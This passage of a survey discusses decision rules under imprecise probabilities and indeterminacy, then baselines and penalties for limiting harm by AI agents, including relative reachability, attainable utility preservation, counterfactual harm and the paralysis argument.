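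To find acts that are never best, he compares an act with slight variants of it. The comparison has to show that, under each distribution, some variant is strictly better, not just that the act is never the only best one. Suppose each unit given to a charity does s units of good, where s ranges from −1 to 1, and the agent can give any whole number of units up to 100. Giving 50 is worse than giving 100 if s is positive and worse than giving nothing if s is negative, so it is never the only best act. But all amounts tie at s = 0, and no lottery beats giving 50 for every s. An even lottery between 0 and 100, for instance, is also worth 50s.

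Thornley's rule also permits both giving nothing and giving 100, since each is the only best act for some values of s. When A and B have separate backgrounds, it permits either. Clifton objects that being best under one distribution is a weak reason to choose an act that may be terrible under others, and he would not let it override other moral considerations. He also doubts that an agent must prefer the lottery, because the preference can vanish once the device has selected an act, as in the coin tree. Thornley's argument refutes the claim that no preference is ever justified, but it leaves most of the practical problem unsolved.

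**Degrees of preference.** Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objects that under maximality a single distribution can block a preference. If A − B ranges from −0.01 to 1,000, either option is permissible, but if trivial evidence raises the lower end to 0.01, the agent must take A. Vinding suggests that preference should come in degrees. When neither option beats the other, one possible measure is the difference between the midpoints of their ranges, divided by the average width of the ranges. If A ranged from 0 to 90 and B from −80 to 10, this would be 80/90, or 0.89 in favor of A. For A and B with separate backgrounds, it is 1/200, or 0.005.

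Mogensen replied that whether an agent should prefer A to B looks like a yes-or-no question, so it is unclear what the degrees measure. Clifton thinks the ends of the ranges are too vague for even the sign of the measure to be reliable. In the example with separate backgrounds, if A's background ran from −103 to 100 instead of from −100 to 100, A's midpoint would fall from 1 to −0.5 and the preference would reverse.

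Clifton also points out that the measure violates independence. Suppose a credal set contains three distributions and all their mixtures. In the last two rows below, the agent also receives a separate payoff that is worth 10 under the first distribution and nothing under the other two.

| Option | First distribution | Second distribution | Third distribution | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
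| F | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F with the payoff | 10 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| G with the payoff | 11 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The measure ranks F above G, but adding the payoff to both options reverses the ranking. This is a serious fault in a rule for long-run consequences, because what the options have in common should not affect the choice.

Clifton would instead start from the midpoint of the difference between two options. F − G ranges from −1 to 3 with or without the payoff, so its midpoint is always 1 and F still ranks above G. He acknowledges that this rule can produce cyclic preferences. Under three distributions, an option worth 2, 2 and −4 would rank above one worth −1, 3 and −2. The second option would rank above one worth 0 under all three, which would rank above the first. An agent with such preferences is vulnerable to the standard money pump.

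**Leaving out what is unclear.** An author writing as Impartial Partially, who also shared second place, defended *bottom-up bracketing*. The agent asks which option is better for each person, ignores the people for whom the answer is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest. If A's extra unit goes to one identifiable person, and it is unclear which option is better for each other person, the agent chooses A even when the backgrounds are separate.

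However, it can also choose an option that another option beats. Suppose A costs one person 1 unit compared with B. It gives a second person 10 + y and a third −y, where y can be anything from −50 to 50. The effect on each of the last two is unclear, so the agent considers only the first person and takes B. But the total effect of A is

−1 + (10 + y) − y = 9

under every distribution. *Top-down bracketing*, which looks for the largest group with a clear overall verdict, chooses A. Impartial Partially's defense is that reasons come from individuals, so a total should not override the only person with a clear complaint. That is a coherent moral view, but an agent built to maximise total utility should reject B by maximality before it brackets anything.

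Bracketing also requires the agent to decide who counts as the same person under different options. Mogensen notes that if a name refers to whoever will exist in a particular place under B, A may be certain to be worse for that person. DiGiovanni found the essay's starting point persuasive, though he would count moments of a person's life instead of whole persons. He still doubts that bracketing will guide many choices. Giving to a malaria charity seems clearly good for some future people and clearly bad for others, and the agent does not know whether the benefits or the harms are larger.

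## When there is no fact about what an option would lead to

There may be no fact about what an option would have led to if the agent never takes it, so even complete knowledge may not be enough to work out its outcome. In a chaotic system with deterministic laws, by contrast, someone who knew the exact starting point could in principle work out everything that followed.

*Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek 2024) gives two reasons why there may be no fact about what an option would lead to. Suppose someone helps an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub.

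If the laws of nature leave some events to chance, a coin that somebody would have tossed after the visit to the pub might have landed either way, and nothing that actually happened settles how it would have landed. Hájek thinks the same goes for which sperm would have fertilised which egg, and therefore for who would have lived in every later generation.

If the laws are deterministic, an exact state of the world fixes its whole future, but "going to the pub" does not pick out an exact state. It leaves open the millisecond when the person would have walked in, and because of chaotic sensitivity, different milliseconds may lead to different people existing and to much better or worse futures. Hájek compares this with the philosopher Caspar Hare's example of a wheel of fortune with alternating red and black sectors. The exact force of a spin determines where the wheel stops. If nobody spins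 it, there is no particular force, so Hare holds that there is no fact about which color would have come up.

A real spin has a particular force and ends on a particular color. But the agent has to compare its options before it acts, so it needs some way to value the ones it won't choose.

### Counterfactual excluded middle

A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would happen, or would have happened, if the agent did a given act. *Counterfactual excluded middle* is the principle that, for any act and any outcome, either the outcome would follow if the agent did the act, or it would not. For example, if nobody tossed a coin, either it would have landed heads if tossed, or it would not have.

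The philosopher Robert Stalnaker accepts the principle. On his account, a counterfactual is true if the outcome occurs in the possible world most like ours among those where the act happens. He assumes there is always exactly one such world. For the untossed coin, it is indeterminate whether this is a world where the coin lands heads or one where it lands tails. However we settle that, one of the two counterfactuals would be true, so "one or the other" is true even though neither is true by itself.

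David Lewis rejected the principle. He allowed several worlds to tie as most similar to ours and counted a counterfactual as true only if the outcome occurs in all the tied worlds. Worlds where the coin lands heads tie with worlds where it lands tails, so "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false. Hájek disagrees with parts of Lewis's account but also considers both statements false.

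Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, distinguishes excluded middle from *counterfactual determinacy*, the stronger assumption that, for every act, some outcome would definitely follow. Stalnaker's account of the coin satisfies excluded middle but not determinacy. Brian Hedden and others are attracted to determinacy.

In *No fact of the middle*, Khoo argues that there are no facts about what would have happened except those that other facts entail. He reasons that nobody could know such further facts, so if they existed, we often could not tell whether regret was fitting in cases where we clearly can. For example, someone who turned down a bad bet on a coin that nobody then tossed has nothing to regret, but they might have something to regret if there were a hidden fact that they would have won. The argument has less force against someone who thinks regret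 should depend on the chances the agent passed up, since hidden facts would then make no difference to whether regret was fitting.

### A bet that looks free

Stalnaker, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper, proposed early versions of causal decision theory that weigh each outcome by the probability that it would follow from the act:

value of A = Σ P(if the agent did A, O would follow) × V(O),

where O runs over the possible outcomes and V(O) is the value of each.

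Gallow shows how this fails without determinacy. Someone offers the agent a $1 bet on heads for a price of $100. If the coin lands heads, the agent is down $99, and if it lands tails, the agent is down $100. Suppose it is indeterminate how the coin would land, and that this makes both "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" false. An agent that knows this gives each statement a probability of zero, so it values the bet at

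0 × (−99) + 0 × (−100) = 0.

Declining is also worth 0, so the theory permits the agent to take a bet that is certain to lose at least $99. The agent would even prefer the bet to a certain loss of $1.

The formula goes wrong because the probabilities of the outcomes add to 0 instead of 1. Cantwell (2012), in *Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory*, notes that on Lewis's account "one outcome or the other would follow" can be true even when the counterfactual for each outcome is false. An agent that treated "lose at least $99" as a single outcome would therefore give it a probability of 1 and turn the bet down. Its choice would depend on how finely it divided the outcomes.

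### Chances instead of outcomes

Lewis's repair replaces the question of what would happen with the question of what the chances would be. Let each K be a hypothesis that gives, for every option, the chance of each outcome if the agent took it. Then

value of A = Σ P(K) × [Σ ch(O | A, K) × V(O)],

where the outer sum runs over the hypotheses K and the inner one over the outcomes O. If the agent is sure that the coin is fair, there is one hypothesis, and Gallow's bet is worth 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.50.

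Brian Skyrms reached nearly the same formula without counterfactuals. He let K describe the factors outside the agent's influence that matter to the outcome, and used the chance of each outcome given those factors and the act. Gallow proves that the two versions agree under some assumptions about chances and the agent's evidence.

In Hájek's own example, a psychopath considers wiring a doomsday device to go off if a fair coin lands heads. Wiring it is obviously wrong because it creates a 1/2 chance that billions of people die. A theory that considers only what would happen misses this, because it is true neither that they would die nor that they would survive.

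Suppose an agent must choose between a sure 4 and an option that pays 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent knows that the coin is fair, the option is worth 5 and the agent should take it. If the agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6, the option is worth between 3 and 6. This is ordinary imprecision about K, and tossing the coin a few hundred times would narrow it.

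The repair requires determinate chances, which may also be missing. Cantwell points out that if the chance of an outcome is 0.4 in one of the most similar worlds and 0.5 in another, then "the chance would be 0.4" and "the chance would be 0.5" are both false, so both get probability zero again. Lewis assumed that this does not happen, though "not without misgivings". Hedden thinks that anyone who doubts that there are determinate outcomes should also doubt that there are determinate chances. The philosopher James Joyce asks us to imagine having one more child than we ever actually have. He says the actual facts don't make any number reasonable as the chance that she would become a dentist.

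Joyce responds by limiting the probability of an outcome. It must be at least the expected chance that the outcome would occur, and at most 1 minus the expected chance that it would not. Suppose the agent has probability q that heads has a determinate chance of 0.5, and probability 1 − q that there is no such chance. The expected chances of heads and of tails are then both 0.5q, so the probability of heads lies between 0.5q and 1 − 0.5q, and the option that pays 10 or 0 is worth between 5q and 10 − 5q.

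| q | Value of the option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 to 6.5 |
| 0 | 0 to 10 |

Joyce's agent still uses one probability within these limits. An agent with no grounds for choosing a single probability could keep the whole range as a credal set. The option would then beat the sure 4 whenever q is above 0.8.

### Reasons and regret

In *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, Hare (2011) distinguishes two things we might mean by what someone objectively ought to do. We might mean what an omniscient, rational creature with appropriate interests would want them to do, or what there is most reason for them to do. He argues that these can differ.

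This could happen with the wheel of fortune. Suppose that red and black are equally likely, that a spin pays 10 on red and 0 on black, and that declining to spin pays 4. If the agent declines, there is no fact about what a spin would have paid, so even an omniscient onlooker can only compare the 4 with an even chance of 10, and would rather the agent had spun. If the agent spins and the wheel stops on black, the onlooker would rather the agent had declined. But if reasons come from the chances, there is most reason to spin in both cases.

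An agent that spins and gets black can therefore regret a definite loss of 4. An agent that declines can regret passing up a better gamble, but it cannot regret missing a win, because there is no fact that it would have won. A reviewer who later compares each spin's result with the sure 4 will find fault with about half the spins, even though spinning was the better choice every time.

### Choosing when there are no chances

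When indeterminacy comes from vague concepts, there may be no chances for a decision rule to use. J. Robert G. Williams (2014) builds his theory in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* around such a case. A man called Alpha is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet, and a man called Omega will come out. The machine alters its occupant just enough to make it indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega. Alpha, who cares only about himself, can either invest some money now, which will make Omega rich, or spend it on a party.

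| Alpha's choice | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Reject | 10 | −90 |

If the machine instead gave Alpha a 50% chance of surviving, investing would be worth 0 and rejecting would be worth −40, so he should invest. With the Cabinet, Alpha may know every physical fact about what will happen and still not know which column to use.

A *sharpening* is one admissible way of settling an indeterminate question. Here one sharpening makes Alpha identical to Omega and the other doesn't. A statement is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. Each sharpening supplies its own probabilities and utilities, so Alpha's state of mind is a set of such pairs. Williams notes that this closely resembles Levi's sets of permissible distributions.

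Williams's rule, known as *Caprice*, permits an act exactly when it maximises expected utility on at least one sharpening. This is E-admissibility with sharpenings in place of distributions, and it permits Alpha either to invest or to reject. It also rules out Gallow's bet without using any chances, because the bet loses $99 or $100 on each sharpening, so declining is better on both.

A further rule, *Randomize*, has Alpha choose each act with a probability equal to the share of sharpenings that recommend it. Williams offers a reason to want such inconstant behavior. Alpha would be treating indeterminate survival as death if he never invested, however large the reward, and as survival if he always invested. He might instead invest only above a certain reward, but Williams thinks this pattern fits best with a theory on which truth comes in degrees, which many philosophers reject. Williams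 aims to show that inconstant choices can be rational, and does not claim to have proved that they are required.

### Later choices

Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to cancel the investment for half the money back. Cancelling leaves Alpha with 5 if he is Omega and −95 if he is not. If he is not Omega, this is better than the −100 he would get by keeping the investment, so Caprice permits him to cancel. But rejecting the investment at the start would have given him 10 or −90, which is 5 more on either sharpening. If Alpha chose at random each time, with independent and even chances, he would incur this avoidable loss a quarter of the time.

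Williams's solution is a scoreboard that initially lists all the sharpenings. Each time Alpha acts, he crosses off those on which his act was not best. Investing was best only on the sharpening where he is Omega, so only that one remains, and on it he should refuse the cancellation. Elga objected to a similar rule for credal sets because it changes an agent's beliefs without evidence. Williams can reply that Alpha's beliefs stay the same and only the scoreboard changes.

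Elga then put a harder case to Williams. Alpha can invest now, reject now, or take a small payment, worth 1, to make the same choice in five minutes. Delaying seems clearly right, since he keeps both options and gains the payment. But Alpha knows that he will choose at random later, with even chances. The expected utility of delaying is therefore

- 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56 if he is Omega, and
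- 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94 if he is not.

Investing now is better on one sharpening and rejecting now is better on the other, so Caprice forbids the delay.

Williams regards this as the wrong result and has two main ways to avoid it. In one, each sharpening recommends a complete plan for every situation that Alpha might face, and at each step Alpha does what some plan still on the scoreboard prescribes. Both sharpenings' plans begin with the delay, because delaying and then investing yields 101, compared with 100 for investing now, and delaying and then rejecting yields −89, compared with −90 for rejecting now. The drawback is that the reason for an act then lies in a vast plan that Alpha never considers.

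In the other, which Williams calls *mind-making*, Alpha forms a new belief when he acts. If he invests, he comes to believe that he will survive as Omega. Each sharpening also includes the assumption that he will later act rationally by its standards, so the delay is worth 101 or −89, depending on the sharpening, and he delays. This keeps the ordinary link between an agent's beliefs and its choices, but Alpha knows that his new belief is arbitrary. For a designer, a scoreboard kept apart from the agent's beliefs looks safer, since an arbitrary belief could affect decisions that have nothing to do with the Cabinet.

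Neither solution allows Alpha to let a fair coin decide. Suppose he is offered the same small payment to hand the choice to a coin now. The values are again 56 and −94, and there is no later choice to reinterpret, so the theory forbids the coin toss. Yet it permits him to delay and then choose at random, which gives the same outcomes with the same chances. Williams accepts this as a surprising prediction of his theory. He adds that tossing a coin and delaying can differ in a longer series of choices, because tossing a coin does not commit Alpha to a sharpening and so gives him no reason to refuse a later offer to cancel.

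### Whether sharpenings belong in a credal set

Suppose the earlier option that yields 10 or 0 now yields 10 on one sharpening and 0 on the other, and the sharpenings have no probabilities. If every weighting of the two sharpenings is allowed, the option's expected utility can be anything from 0 to 10.

| What settles the payoff | Value of the option | Γ-maximin | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
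| A coin known to be fair | 5 | takes the option | permits only the option |
| A coin with a chance of heads between 0.3 and 0.6 | 3 to 6 | takes the sure 4 | permits both |
| Two sharpenings, with every weighting allowed | 0 to 10 | takes the sure 4 | permits both |

The rules give the same answers in the last two rows, which is the main appeal of treating sharpenings like members of a credal set. An agent can use one method for both problems, and if an option is better on every sharpening, the agent can choose it regardless of how the indeterminacy might be settled.

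A credal set normally includes mixtures of its members, but Williams thinks that adding mixtures of sharpenings would be "utterly ad hoc". Williams gives an example in *Classicism and Indeterminacy* in which a bag contains a patch of color, and someone is half confident that the patch is clearly red and half confident that it is borderline. Their confidence that the patch is red should be 1 on a sharpening that counts the borderline patch as red, and 0.5 on a sharpening that does not. An equal mixture of the two would give 0.75, which is wrong on both sharpenings.

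Leaving out the mixtures does not affect Γ-maximin, interval dominance or maximality, because an expected utility under a mixture always lies between the values it combines. But it can change which options are E-admissible, as it did when the credal set held only two experts' opinions about a coin. If mixtures counted, letting a fair coin decide for Alpha would be E-admissible, because it is best when his survival has a weight between 0.08 and 0.12. Caprice forbids it because it is not best on either sharpening.

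Williams gives a medical case with this structure. A patient is on the borderline between life and death, and the doctor can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a cheap and mediocre one, or none. A doctor who was merely uncertain whether the patient was alive might reasonably compromise on the cheap treatment, but on Williams's theory a doctor who knows that this is indeterminate may not choose it. That follows if choosing commits the doctor to one way of settling whether the patient is alive. But a hospital that must treat many such patients has good reason to prefer a policy that does fairly well on both sharpenings, and maximality would permit that policy.

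Evidence can also reduce ignorance, but not indeterminacy. If the payoff depends on a covered coin that someone has already tossed, an agent that gives heads a probability of 0.5 would pay up to 2 to look. It could then take the option on heads and the sure 4 on tails, which raises its expected payoff from 5 to 7. If the payoff is indeterminate, no observation can settle it, so an agent wastes any resources it spends trying to shrink its set. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's reliability threshold cannot narrow the set either, because no sharpening is better supported than another.

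Some indeterminate outcomes do have weights, though. Chancy laws supply them directly. For Hare's wheel, the sharpenings are the exact forces with which someone might have spun it. If the sectors are narrow, any smooth distribution over those forces gives red a weight of about half, for the same reason that smooth distributions mix in a chaotic system. Cantwell's theory gives weights to sharpenings in general. He represents the agent's beliefs by probabilities over combinations of a possible history and a way of selecting the most similar one. Because these probabilities add up to 1, the problem with Gallow's bet cannot arise. However, his theory takes the weights as given, so it does not help with the Cabinet.

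The agent should use weights where they are available. Hájek warns that if indeterminacy about the long run left acts unranked, it would be indeterminate whether donating to Oxfam is better than going on a killing spree, which he considers absurd. Leaving sharpenings unweighted would have this result, because each act would be better than the other on some sharpenings.

Later, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) compared three kinds of view about what to do when it is indeterminate what one morally ought to do. He also allowed in his earlier paper that different kinds of indeterminacy may call for different attitudes, which fits the contrast between the wheel and the Cabinet.

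An agent that faces both ignorance and indeterminacy can record them separately. Suppose Alpha is half confident that he will enter the Cabinet. He is sure to survive if he doesn't, but if he does, it is indeterminate whether he survives. His probability of surviving is then 1 on one sharpening and 0.5 on the other. If he learns that he won't enter, it becomes 1 on both, and if he learns that he will, it becomes 1 on the first and 0 on the second. He can learn from evidence whether he will enter, but not which sharpening to use if he does.

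## Limits on harm measured against a baseline

A designer may want an agent to limit the harm it does, even when an act's benefits outweigh the harm. Harm is comparative, so if a patient dies after an operation, the operation harmed her only if she would have lived longer without it. Philosophers call this the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an act harms someone if they would have been better off had the agent not done it.

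The phrase "had the agent not done it" does not specify what the agent would have done instead. An agent with a limit on harm therefore needs a *baseline*, the course of events to which it compares the effects of its acts.

### Four baselines

Suppose an agent manages savings of 100 units, which lose 10 units a month in a falling market. In the first month, it makes a trade that gains 30, so after that month's loss the savings are 120. The owner has instructed the agent to move everything into cash when the market falls. The agent is considering an act that would leave 95 units at the end of the second month.

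| Baseline | Savings at the end of the second month | Harm if the agent leaves 95 |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | 100 | 5 |
| Doing nothing throughout | 80 | 0 |
| Doing nothing from now on | 110 | 15 |
| A designated default, here the owner's instruction | 120 | 25 |

The starting state is the easiest baseline to record, but it makes the agent answerable for changes it did not cause. If the agent had never traded, the savings would still have fallen to 80, a harm of 20 measured against this baseline. An agent that tried to minimise such harm would resist all change, including changes that people make on purpose.

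If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the falling market no longer counts against the agent. However, the agent can then lose the 30 units it gained earlier, and the loss doesn't count as harm. If the limit covers gains as well as losses, the agent even has a reason to throw the gain away, because only a result of 80 counts as no change. The first month's trade also counts again every month, because the savings still differ from what they would have been without it.

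*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) measures harm against what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, a baseline called *stepwise inaction*. This baseline avoids penalising one act repeatedly, and an agent that does nothing never incurs a penalty. But it does not penalise damage that would also follow from doing nothing, as Victoria Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). For example, a self-driving car that stops steering may crash, so crashing deliberately would count as no worse than the baseline. They suggested following the road as a better baseline for a car, but noted that such baselines are hard to define for tasks in general.

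A designated default solves the car's problem if someone can specify a sensible default for each task. The default can also be to let a person decide. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to compare an agent's expected performance with that of an agent that always hands the decision to a human, though this baseline is poor if the human makes poor decisions.

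### Penalties for side effects

Much of the work on baselines comes from AI safety research on *side effects*, the unintended changes an agent causes while doing a task. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein wrote about low-impact AI in 2017. Krakovna and colleagues then developed *relative reachability*, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been at the baseline. An agent that breaks a vase is penalised because it can no longer reach any state where the vase is whole.

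Alexander Turner and colleagues generalised this idea in 2020 as *attainable utility preservation*. The agent has some extra goals in addition to its task, and the penalty depends on how much an act changes its ability to achieve them. If R(a) is the task reward for act a, and Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could achieve extra goal i after doing a, the agent maximises

R(a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|,

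where λ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose an act earns a task reward of 5, lowers the agent's ability to achieve one extra goal from 8 to 2, and raises its ability to achieve another from 4 to 6. The average change is 4, so the act scores 1 if λ is 1 and −3 if λ is 2. Doing nothing scores 0 if it earns no reward, so the agent acts in the first case but not in the second.

Recent work has changed both parts of the penalty. The penalty in the 2025 paper on altruism counts only decreases, which would reduce the average change in this example from 4 to 3. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows scores other than Qᵢ and adjusts λ while the agent is working, with a guarantee on how often the agent violates its limit. Nobody has to guess λ in advance, but someone still has to choose a score that reflects what matters.

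*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that these penalties protect the agent's own future options. They do not measure harm to people directly, so an act could leave all of those options intact and still injure someone.

### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), define harm by its effect on the person's own utility. Let d be the default act. If the agent does a and the outcome is y, the harm is

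h(a, y) = Σ P(d would have led to y\* | a, y) × max{0, U(d, y\*) − U(a, y)},

where the sum runs over the outcomes y\* that the default might have led to. The agent averages this over the possible outcomes y to get the expected harm before it acts. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit. An act's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus that of the default.

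Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Its recovery rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so its recovery rate is also 0.8. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, both treatments have an expected utility of 0.8.

Anyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered untreated. If the fatal reaction is equally common among patients who would have recovered untreated and those who would not, the share of all patients harmed is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Both treatments raise expected utility by 0.3, but treatment 1 does so with a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and treatment 2 with a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1.

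A *harm-averse* agent maximises expected utility minus λ times expected harm. When λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8, treatment 2 scores 0.7 and no treatment scores 0.5, so the agent chooses treatment 1.

The default affects these results. If a patient's natural recovery, response to treatment 1 and reaction to treatment 2 are independent, the expected harm of each option is as follows.

| Option | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
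|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

Richens and colleagues would measure a drug's harm against a placebo, but a negligent doctor's harm against standard care. A doctor who withholds treatment 1 does no harm compared with a placebo, but does an expected harm of 0.3 compared with standard care. Choosing the baseline therefore involves a judgment about what the agent owes people, which the definition leaves to the designer.

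An agent that learned to dislike deaths after treatment 2 would choose correctly between these treatments without using counterfactuals. But if treatment 2 became the harmless one while both recovery rates stayed at 80%, the outcome data would look the same, and the agent would still choose treatment 1. Richens and colleagues prove that any objective based only on the act, its context and its outcome can go wrong in a similar way, if the outcomes matter enough to the person's utility.

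Harm aversion differs from caution. In another of their examples, an assistant manages an investment whose return has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the stake by up to 20, add a sure $10 to the return, or cancel the investment for $80. The default is to leave the investment unchanged.

An agent that subtracts λ times the variance never takes the sure $10. By their formulas, it either multiplies the stake by at least 1.6 or cancels the investment. A harm-averse agent takes the sure $10 only if λ is above about 11.9. With λ at 10, it counts harm 11 times as heavily as benefit but still multiplies the stake by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. A designer who wants to rule out such losses needs a separate limit on risk.

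### What experiments can show about harm

Calculating counterfactual harm requires knowing how the same patient would have fared under two different acts. Even a perfect randomised trial does not show this. Suppose 80% of patients recover with a treatment and 50% recover without it. Let h now be the share who would recover without the treatment but do not recover with it. The patients then divide into four groups:

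| Patients who would recover | Share |
|---|---|
| with or without the treatment | 0.5 − h |
| only with the treatment | 0.3 + h |
| only without the treatment | h |
| in neither case | 0.2 − h |

These shares give the observed recovery rates whatever h is. No share can be negative, so h can be anything from 0 to 0.2. In general, if a share p recovers with the treatment and a share q without it, h lies between

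max(0, q − p) and min(q, 1 − p).

A larger trial would measure p and q more precisely but would not remove this range, because Treatments 1 and 2 fit the same trial results even though h is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2.

Suppose the designer tells the agent to harm no more than 5% of patients. If the agent applies the limit to the upper bound, 20%, it must withhold the treatment, even though 30 more patients in every 100 would recover with it. If it applies the limit to the lower bound, 0, it may give the treatment, even though the treatment might kill as many as 20 in 100.

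Neither version works well as a general rule. The lower bound is 0 whenever a treatment does not reduce the overall recovery rate, so a limit on it cannot forbid such a treatment. The upper bound is at most 5% only if at least 95% of patients recover with the treatment or at most 5% recover without it. A limit on the upper bound would therefore forbid most of the useful treatments for diseases that people often survive.

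A penalty is less abrupt. The harm-averse value of the treatment is 0.8 − λh, compared with 0.5 for no treatment. An agent that uses Γ-maximin over the range of h gives the treatment when λ is below 1.5. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies such a penalty, subtracting a multiple of the harm rate relative to a reference act or baseline policy. Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on harm when the agent lacks a full causal model. This is safe but has the same drawback as before.

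Information about individual patients can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test divides patients into two equal groups. In the first, 100% recover with treatment and 80% without it. In the second, 60% recover with treatment and 20% without it. The overall rates are still 80% and 50%, but h must be 0 in the first group and at most 0.2 in the second. The overall upper bound therefore falls to 0.1, and the agent can treat the first group even under the strict limit.

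This helps only if h has a definite value. Some accounts of counterfactuals allow that there may be no fact about whether a treated patient would have recovered without treatment. In that case, part of the range may remain no matter how much the agent learns.

### An act that changes who dies

Chaos creates a different problem, even for an agent that knows every probability exactly. Suppose each of 8 billion people has a 1% chance of dying within a year, and that any departure from the baseline redraws who dies. This exaggerates how quickly a small act could affect everyone, but it simplifies the arithmetic.

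About 80 million people die at the baseline, and about 80 million die if the agent acts. A given person dies if the agent acts but would have lived at the baseline with probability 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The number of such people is

8 billion × 0.0099 = 79.2 million.

Under the act, an expected 79.2 million people die who would have survived at the baseline, and the same number survive who would have died. Another 800,000 die either way. The 79.2 million deaths count as the act's expected counterfactual harm, even though nobody's risk of dying has changed.

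A fixed limit on this harm would forbid almost every act. A penalty would be nearly as restrictive, because a λ of 0.001 would subtract the equivalent of 79,200 lives from the value of any act other than the default. An agent that could save 1,000 people would then have to refuse to do so. The default would have a harm of 0, but only because the agent would be comparing the default with itself.

"Do nothing" and "follow the road" each describe many possible acts. A car can follow the road at slightly different speeds, and each speed would change who dies. If the agent compared every act, including the default, with a new instance of the default, each act would have an expected harm of 79.2 million. A penalty for harm would then be the same for every act and wouldn't affect the agent's choice, but a fixed limit would forbid every act.

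### The paralysis argument

Many moral theories include a *constraint* against harming people, under which killing one person is wrong even if it would save several others. Nye (2014) argues in *Chaos and Constraints* that chaos makes such constraints impossible to live by. Even a hermit who only tends a garden will perform millions of small acts, which can reasonably be expected to cause some deaths and prevent roughly as many others. A constraint does not let the lives saved make up for the deaths, so the hermit would have to stop acting and waste away.

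Constraints can have exceptions for very large benefits, but Nye argues that such exceptions would not help. In the example with 8 billion people, suppose a constraint allows killing only if it saves more than five people for each death. The agent would have to save more than 396 million people to justify 79.2 million deaths. The chaotic effects of its action would save 79.2 million, so it would have to save more than 316.8 million others predictably. Nye concludes that there are no such constraints.

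MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, reach a similar result with a different argument. They imagine enchanted dice that give $1 to anyone who rolls them, but a low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone. Most people who accept a constraint against harming would say rolling is wrong. MacAskill and Mogensen compare this with driving to the shops, which affects who is born and, through those people, who lives and dies long afterward.

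Their argument depends on two asymmetries. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it, and also stronger than the reasons to provide an equal benefit. Whether someone brings about a benefit or allows it to happen makes no comparable difference. For example, if someone has one vial of medicine and can either use it to save one person or let someone else use it to save five, they should let the other person use it.

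For example, an agent might value doing harm at −2, allowing harm at −1, and a benefit at +1 whether it causes or allows the benefit. If an unpredictable harm and an unpredictable benefit are equally likely, driving is worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, while staying still is worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0. With enough unpredictable effects, the total difference outweighs any ordinary reason to drive.

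It is less clear that staying still only allows harm. MacAskill and Mogensen describe an earthquake that throws one person on top of another. If the person on top stays still, the one underneath suffocates, and it seems wrong to say that the person on top merely allowed the death. MacAskill and Mogensen are not sure the argument supports immobility, but they think that if it doesn't, it requires something almost as unattractive, such as never planning anything. If an AI agent has a designated default, its designer has already decided which behavior counts as harmless.

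MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to resolve this problem by accepting a very demanding duty to improve the long-run future. An act that reduces the risk of human extinction, for example, may have expected benefits large enough to weigh against its unpredictable harms. But accepting this duty means that "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". An agent built to follow this principle could hardly do ordinary work, and it would need reliable estimates of its effects on the far future.

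### Limiting the change in each person's risk

A less drastic reply is to limit how much an act may raise any person's risk compared with the baseline. When an act only changes at random who dies, each person's risk is 1% before and after, so the limit permits it. The limit still forbids poisoning someone, because that raises the victim's risk. Applying the limit requires only the probabilities, not a fact about who would have died.

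MacAskill and Mogensen object to a similar reply with a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance that will not brake for a pedestrian if stopping would cause more than one patient on board to die. Suppose the town has 100,000 residents who face equal risks, and each year the ambulance would save ten patients and run over two pedestrians. Everyone's annual risk of death would fall by 8 in 100,000, so the limit would allow the purchase, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to use the ambulance.

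Someone who thinks that lower risk for everyone justifies a policy can accept this result. But a limit on risk gives up part of the usual constraint, because it permits a policy of killing some people to save more if nobody can tell in advance who will be killed. A designer who objects to the ambulance could add a separate rule against running people over.

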